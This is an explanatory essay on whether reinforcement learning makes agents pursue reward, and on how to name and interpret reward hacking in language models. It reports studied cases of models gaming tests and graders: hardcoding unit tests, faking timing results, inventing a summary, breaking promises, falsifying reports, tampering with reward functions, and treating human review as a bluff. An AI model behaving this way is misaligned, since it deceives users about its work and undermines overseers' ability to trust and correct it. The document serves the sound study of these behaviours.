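Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, made the main objection to Turner's forecast. He argued that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a neural network's parameters, tends to find policies that collect a lot of reward. Once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to collect more reward than trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time.

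This undermines Turner's point about selection, which assumed that reward and task completion always go together, when in practice they seldom match exactly. Another commenter gave the example of an AI that learns from human ratings and can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highly. Christiano also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because human brains seem to do much besides search for policies that get high reward.

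Turner replied that Christiano had given a possibly good reason why gradient descent *should* produce reward-seekers, but had not described the steps by which it would. A network that learns to leave mazes has to distinguish exits from walls to choose a direction, but it has no similar need to represent the memory location that stores its reward.

Turner added that an agent influences its own training data. For example, an agent that has been rewarded with 1 point for each raspberry it finds might face a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead of raspberries, it can stay out of the maze and avoid that change. A third commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict how a reward would affect its values can also predict the reward, and should pursue it. Turner would answer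 that predicting a reward is not the same as wanting it. That answer is coherent, but it assumes that the agent cared about raspberries before it could make such predictions.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, defended a weaker version of the argument. Christiano had objected that incomplete exploration could lead an agent to value the task instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Byrnes replied with a case where they match only in the first few examples. The agent might then come to want task completion, reward, or both. If it wants task completion and is already smart enough to control its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where the two no longer match. Other features of training can also favour one policy even when another earns slightly more reward.

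Much therefore depends on how early and how often training separates reward from the task. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just a few training levels made a large difference, which gives Christiano some support. But Turner and Byrnes imagine a more capable agent that would recognize such levels as a threat to its goal and avoid them, which the CoinRun agent couldn't do.

Christiano's comment also led to a correction. The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Christiano asked how, if so, a language model that began with only statistical associations could ever start thinking about the meanings of words. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this claim as a general description. The essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which allows training to create new computations as well as strengthen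 old ones.

### Was the point new, and did Turner overstate it?

Evan Hubinger and one of his co-authors replied that their paper "Risks from Learned Optimization", published in June 2019, three years before the essay, already contained its main idea. Hubinger said the paper was explicit that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes a specified reward function, and that most serious alignment researchers now understood this. The co-author added that the paper's account of deceptive models makes no sense unless training reinforces computations that already exist in the model. On this view, whether to call the reward function an "objective" is only a question of terminology.

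Turner answered that the paper mostly discusses what training selects for, not which computations a particular reward strengthens, and that calling reward an objective misleads people. He accepted that its authors understood the mechanism, and after rereading an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, he gave previous writers more credit. The critics seem right about the basic point, because an agent that learns to seek red things instead of doors is not pursuing its reward. But the 2019 paper only allowed for a gap between the reward and the learned goal, and Turner went further by arguing that we should normally expect one.

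Richard Ngo recognized an idea he had tried to express himself, but thought Turner had stated it far too strongly. Turner had told researchers to distrust any argument that assumes agents optimize reward. Ngo replied that this was fair only if the people making those arguments had confused reward with the agent's goal, and he thought fewer had done so than Turner believed. Turner considered this possibility and rejected it. *Reward is Enough* argues that maximizing reward could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, and Turner had spent 15 minutes looking for reinforcement learning researchers who made his point against it and found none.

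That search is weak evidence, but Turner later gave a better example. In a retrospective posted below the essay, he describes a workshop talk in which Yoshua Bengio presented reward maximization as the default result of reinforcement learning and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. A reader suggested that Bengio meant only that training *searches* for a policy that maximizes reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about the trained policies, although Bengio later seemed to soften the claim.

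Byrnes mostly agreed with the essay but found it too broad and too confident. "Reinforcement learning" describes a type of problem, and the algorithms for it are so varied that he was reluctant to generalize about them. He would have softened Turner's "won't" to "won't necessarily", leaving open that some agents do pursue reward. The original essay had allowed that the choice of algorithm might matter, and the 2023 note partly meets this objection. But Byrnes would have restricted the argument differently, to a class of model-based algorithms that includes human learning. That restriction better fits the claim that agents protect their values, because an agent has to foresee what the button would do to it before it can decide not to press it.

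### Gwern's two-armed bandit

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the thesis fails even with the 2023 restriction, because a model-free algorithm can produce a policy that behaves like a model-based one. His example is a two-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or "arms", that give a reward of 1 or 0.

If a simple network receives no input, outputs "left" or "right", and is rewarded only for "left", training with REINFORCE teaches it to choose left. If training then stops and the rewards are swapped, the network keeps choosing left and gets no reward. If training resumes, it slowly learns to choose right, and it has to relearn just as slowly after another swap. Gwern agrees that reward is not this network's optimization target, because the network has only learned an action that used to be rewarded.

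The same algorithm can also train a recurrent network, which has a memory and receives the history of its rewards as input. After a swap, this network chooses the wrong arm perhaps five times and then abruptly changes to the other, though its parameters stay frozen throughout. In effect, it has learned to estimate the probability that a swap has occurred and to choose whichever arm is more likely to give a reward.

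The delay makes sense if the rewards are somewhat random. Suppose the better arm gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the worse one 30 percent, and that there is a 2 percent chance that a swap has just happened, or odds of 1 to 49. Each failure multiplies those odds by 7/3, because failures are that much more likely on the worse arm. After four failures in a row, the probability of a swap is about 38 percent, and the network should stay with its current arm. After five, it is about 59 percent, and the network should switch.

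REINFORCE contains no model of the bandit and does no planning, but the policy it produced tracks reward and adapts to get more of it. Gwern compares this to evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who can, and concludes that an algorithm's limitations need not carry over to what it produces. Turner had used evolution to argue that selecting for something need not produce an agent that pursues it. Both inferences seem sound.

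In an exchange with Gwern, Turner said that the essay had analysed only the model-free case but that its lesson was broader. He argued that whether a system is a reward optimizer depends on how much of its optimization comes from explicit search for reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest expected reward, would be a reward optimizer. According to Turner, the game-playing program AlphaZero would not, because it searches using a learned estimate of how good each position is. Gwern counts AlphaZero as optimizing reward and regards the methods that Turner's argument covers as narrow and largely obsolete.

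The bandit example shows that we can't conclude a policy won't pursue reward just because a model-free algorithm trained it. The example doesn't refute the definitional claim, since the simple network had the same reward function and did not pursue reward after the swap. It also doesn't refute Turner's account of what reward does during training, because REINFORCE updated both networks by the same rule.

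The bandit example doesn't settle whether agents will value reward above their tasks. The recurrent network's only task is to collect reward, so it never faces the choice in the pizza test. To apply that test, researchers would have to give an agent some other task, let it observe its rewards, and make it choose between the task and the reward.

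## Is it reward hacking when a language model cheats on a task?

Suppose a programmer asks a language model to write a function that squares numbers, and gives it two unit tests, short programs that check the function's output. One test checks that the function returns 9 for the input 3, and the other checks that it returns 16 for the input 4. The model writes a function that returns 9 for 3, 16 for 4 and 0 for everything else. The function passes both tests without squaring its input.

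Many researchers call this reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, collects more elaborate cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), mostly from OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its program found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of its runs. On one task from another set, where it could read the scoring code, it cheated in every run. It often seemed to know that users would object. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

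Newer models also cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that METR detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR adds in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its evaluations. It uses "reward hacking" because the term is commonly used this way, and it takes the cheating as evidence that o3 learned to cheat for reward in training and now does the same on similar tasks. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because METR's tests don't examine training.

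### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (March 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes separate names for what happens in training and what happens in METR's tests.

In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores highly, though developers would have preferred that it didn't. The boat in CoastRunners is an example. The term describes a relation between the model M, the reward function R that trained it, and the true reward R′. Nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone, because the diagnosis depends on what R rewarded.

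In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. It exploits a proxy it knows about, such as a set of unit tests, and violates the user's intention. A transcript can be enough to identify task gaming, whatever training produced the behavior.

The two often occur together. If a company rewards a model for passing tests and the model learns to overwrite them, the misspecified reward has reinforced task gaming. But each can also occur alone. Developers often train a language model against a preference model, which predicts what answers people will like. If the preference model scores flattery higher than the developers intended, the language model learns to flatter. The reward was misspecified, but the model has not cheated on any task a user set.

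The opposite case needs a model that cheats although its training rewarded only honest work. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, built one from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

- They gave the model coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, it had to write code that treated the wrong case as an exception.
- A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if this required such exceptions. It hacked the tests in 28 percent of its answers.
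- The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, discarded the hacks and checked many of the remaining answers by hand. This left 146 honest solutions.
- They fine-tuned the model on these solutions after removing the prompt that had encouraged hacking.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the encouraging prompt in place during fine-tuning, the hack rate fell instead.

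The increase in hacking probably came from the reasoning before each honest solution. Half of these reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32 percent contained a stated plan to pass them, and 20 percent mentioned that one was wrong. Fine-tuning on them probably taught the model to think about tests without being told to, which sometimes led to hacks. Training on the same data also raised the hack rate of the larger GPT-4o. It lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but by less than ordinary training did.

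The labels in this experiment were perfect only as judgments of the final code. A judge who also rejected suspicious reasoning would have discarded some of the answers, so one could still blame the feedback. The same problem of "good outputs produced for bad reasons" complicated the outer/inner distinction. Azarbal and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, which has no explicit reward function, and they think their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Still, the experiment shows that when a model games a task, this doesn't prove that its training rewarded cheating.

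The choice of remedy depends on why the model cheats. If a faulty reward taught it to cheat, developers can repair the scoring code. METR prefers this to punishing the model whenever a monitor catches it, because punishment may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. But if the model learned persistence from well-specified tasks and that persistence led it to cheat, there may be no faulty reward to repair. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* then suggests changing the model's disposition, so that it gives less weight to appearing successful and admits defeat more readily. Telling the model not to cheat may not be enough, since o3 still planned to cheat in most runs of one task after METR added instructions such as "do not cheat".

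### The objection to calling it reward hacking

Steven Byrnes objects to both "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as names for this behaviour. The CoastRunners boat got a high reward for circling, but if o3 deletes a unit test while working for a user, Byrnes asks what objective it scores highly on. The user didn't want cheating, and deleting a test doesn't satisfy the literal request to "debug the code" either. If the user also wrote "don't cheat", the model has done the opposite of what the user specified.

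Byrnes would rather call it "lying and cheating" or "loophole-finding". He also suggests "generalizing from a training process that incentivized reward-hacking", which at least makes the hypothesis explicit. That hypothesis may be false, and Byrnes thinks the current usage implies it without argument.

A researcher who defended the broader usage replied that most tasks have a goal, which is what people want, and a proxy, which is how they score the result. In METR's tests the proxy is the evaluation score, and the model scores highly on it. Suppose someone builds a test environment for a friend, and a model finds an undesirable way to score well in it. The researcher argued that it would be odd if the builder could not call this specification gaming until the friend said whether the score had been used for training.

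That argument works for METR's cases but not for Byrnes's example, where no one is scoring the model. The researcher largely accepted this, and agreed that a model which edits tests without fooling the user isn't gaming a specification. By the end of the exchange, the researcher was inclined to use "specification gaming" for exploits both during and after training, and "reward hacking" mostly for those during training.

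Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define "deployment-time specification gaming" similarly in their May 2026 paper. They count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. In one of their settings, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article it had never seen. This counts as gaming under their definition, regardless of how Anthropic trained the model.

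Their results also show why a name that leaves the cause open is useful. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 percent. The increase averaged 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. Training therefore seems to matter, but the comparison doesn't show whether these models had been rewarded for similar exploits or had generalized from harmless reasoning.

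### Does cheating show that models pursue reward?

Many people took the spread of such cheating as evidence against Turner's 2022 forecast that trained agents would not primarily value reward. Turner replied in December 2025 that the term "reward hacking" had misled them. He reads the 2016 definition as covering both *reward optimization* and specification gaming. In reward optimization, an AI tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. Hardcoding the answers to unit tests is an example of specification gaming. Turner says that nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, while his forecast was about reward optimization. The term had confused him too, and he drafted a post conceding that the forecast was partly wrong before he remembered what it was about.

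Olli Järviniemi, who had praised the 2022 essay, interprets the same evidence differently. He calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests a real example of reward-seeking, though he is unsure how deep or strategic such behaviour will become. The disagreement is partly about words. Järviniemi counts as reward-seeking any behaviour that one would predict by assuming that models optimize for reward, which includes hacking unit tests. Turner asks whether a model would choose reward or a completed task if it could have only one. A model that hardcodes answers may regard passing the tests as its task, in which case it doesn't face that choice.

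Turner's main evidence is a reward tampering experiment from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, some models then rewrote their own reward functions, which they had never been trained to do. The models did this in less than 1 percent of trials, but neither retraining them not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

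Turner takes the low rate as confirmation that models don't care to tamper even when they easily can, while Denison and colleagues found it striking that tampering appeared at all. Both readings fit the numbers. But the experiment was a weak test of Turner's broader claim, because an agent can choose actions for the reward they bring without ever changing the reward function.

### What Turner retracted, and what would prove the forecast wrong

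Turner does withdraw one argument. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent wouldn't yet have learned about reward at that stage. But language models learn about reward and reinforcement learning from text before that training begins, so they may already have thoughts about getting reward, which the training can then strengthen.

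Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have learned the stereotype that smart AIs always chase reward, and may act on it once they see themselves as smart AIs. It also seems easier than he expected to get a language model to prioritize reward deliberately, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer "spontaneously".

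He set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a model that, when it can either get more reward or complete the task but not both, chooses the reward in over 70 percent of cases across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the model to maximize reward. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

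A second prediction concerns the word "spontaneously". To refute it, researchers would also have to rule out that the model was imitating what it had read about misaligned AI, for instance by repeating the result with a model that had never seen text about AI.

The requirement to influence the signal makes the prediction narrower than Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer. A model could meet that definition without tampering with anything, and this would not contradict the prediction.

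### Models that reason about how they are scored

Evidence from 2026 bears more directly on whether models pursue reward. In March, OpenAI reported a rise in what it calls "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario a model has been given. The researchers studied saved versions of o3 from reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The model also speculated about hidden tests and sometimes wrote that it wanted to maximize its final reward. In at least one environment, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase.

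The same report found very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period, so the model seems to have learned to think about graders without often being rewarded for cheating. This is another reason not to infer a model's motives from its rate of reward hacking.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) simplifies the question by having a model choose a number. The prompt gives an instruction but also hints that the model will be rewarded for choosing an odd number instead. As training went on, the o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the hint. They also came to follow it when it was labeled "score" or "grade", but not when it was labeled "cost" or "loss", so the model wasn't simply obeying any number that stood out in the prompt.

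A late checkpoint decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said this would be misaligned and unwanted. When told that humans would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, it sometimes concluded that the threat was a bluff. The released version of o3 followed the hints less often than the late checkpoint, presumably because of its later safety training.

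This is closer to the choice in Turner's pizza example than hacking unit tests is, because the model gives the answer it expects to be rewarded instead of the one it was told to give. But this is one artificial task, and the model doesn't try to alter the reward signal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Stating a grader's preference in the prompt has a weakness, since the model may suspect a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, that treat a false claim as true. They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers some feature f while an opposing authority D, such as the developer, prefers its absence. The other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

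gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f),

where G is the grader and R is how often the copy's output shows the feature. The opposing authority is needed because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it, and follow it for their sake.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete a coding task. A late o3 checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted task completion. The difference was smaller for an early checkpoint, which broke the promise 40 and 24 percent of the time. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

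The method also gives some support to Järviniemi's view that hacking and reward-seeking are linked. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to produce a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats by editing test files. Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach both this version and the original model conflicting claims about whether graders like a certain way of writing lists in code. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original and 86 for the version that cheats. The documents never mentioned the cheats it had learned, so it seems to have acquired a more general tendency to please graders. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose much less, from 2 to 15 points.

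These results weaken the claim in *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, published four months earlier, that nobody had yet observed a reward-seeker. They also matter for the terminology, because if a model pursues reward, earning it becomes a task, and exploiting a misspecified reward starts to look like task gaming.

However, the results don't meet Turner's conditions. The o3 checkpoint completed the coding task by breaking its promise, so it didn't give up the task for reward. The trend over training also comes from a single run, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively before the method worked reliably. They define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, which includes pleasing the grader for the sake of some other goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter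 account of the work, explains that reward-seeking and reward hacking don't imply each other. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, and a reward-seeker can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

### Why the motive stays uncertain

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) lists several motives that could produce the same high-scoring behaviour. A model might want reward for the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward). It might care only about the return that reinforces its present action, or it might want developers to deploy it. These are all kinds of "fitness-seeking", the pursuit of whatever leads training to select a model. A schemer would also score well, but only as a means to some long-term goal. The essay uses "reward hacking" for hardcoding test answers by habit, which it does not count as fitness-seeking.

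The mathematics of training shows how closely two of these motives can coincide. The return for an action at step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ discounts later rewards. Language models often get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, the return for every action then equals the reward for the whole episode. A model that cares only about its current action will behave exactly like one that cares about the episode, and training can't favour either.

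Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to separate some of the motives. Developers would truthfully tell an AI that it can control its own training process in an isolated container, then see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants reward now should accept the offer, but one that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and the late o3 checkpoint's doubts about human review suggest that a model might not believe it.

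Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Turner gives four explanations for a sentence like "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs in its training data talk, seeking reward as a means to another goal, or valuing reward for itself. Only the last would contradict his forecast. OpenAI's checkpoints used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and increasingly mentioned "watchers" and a "scoreboard".

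A model can also think about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In OpenAI's test of whether a model will falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of answers at the late o3 checkpoint to 2.7 percent in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to act well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about oversight.
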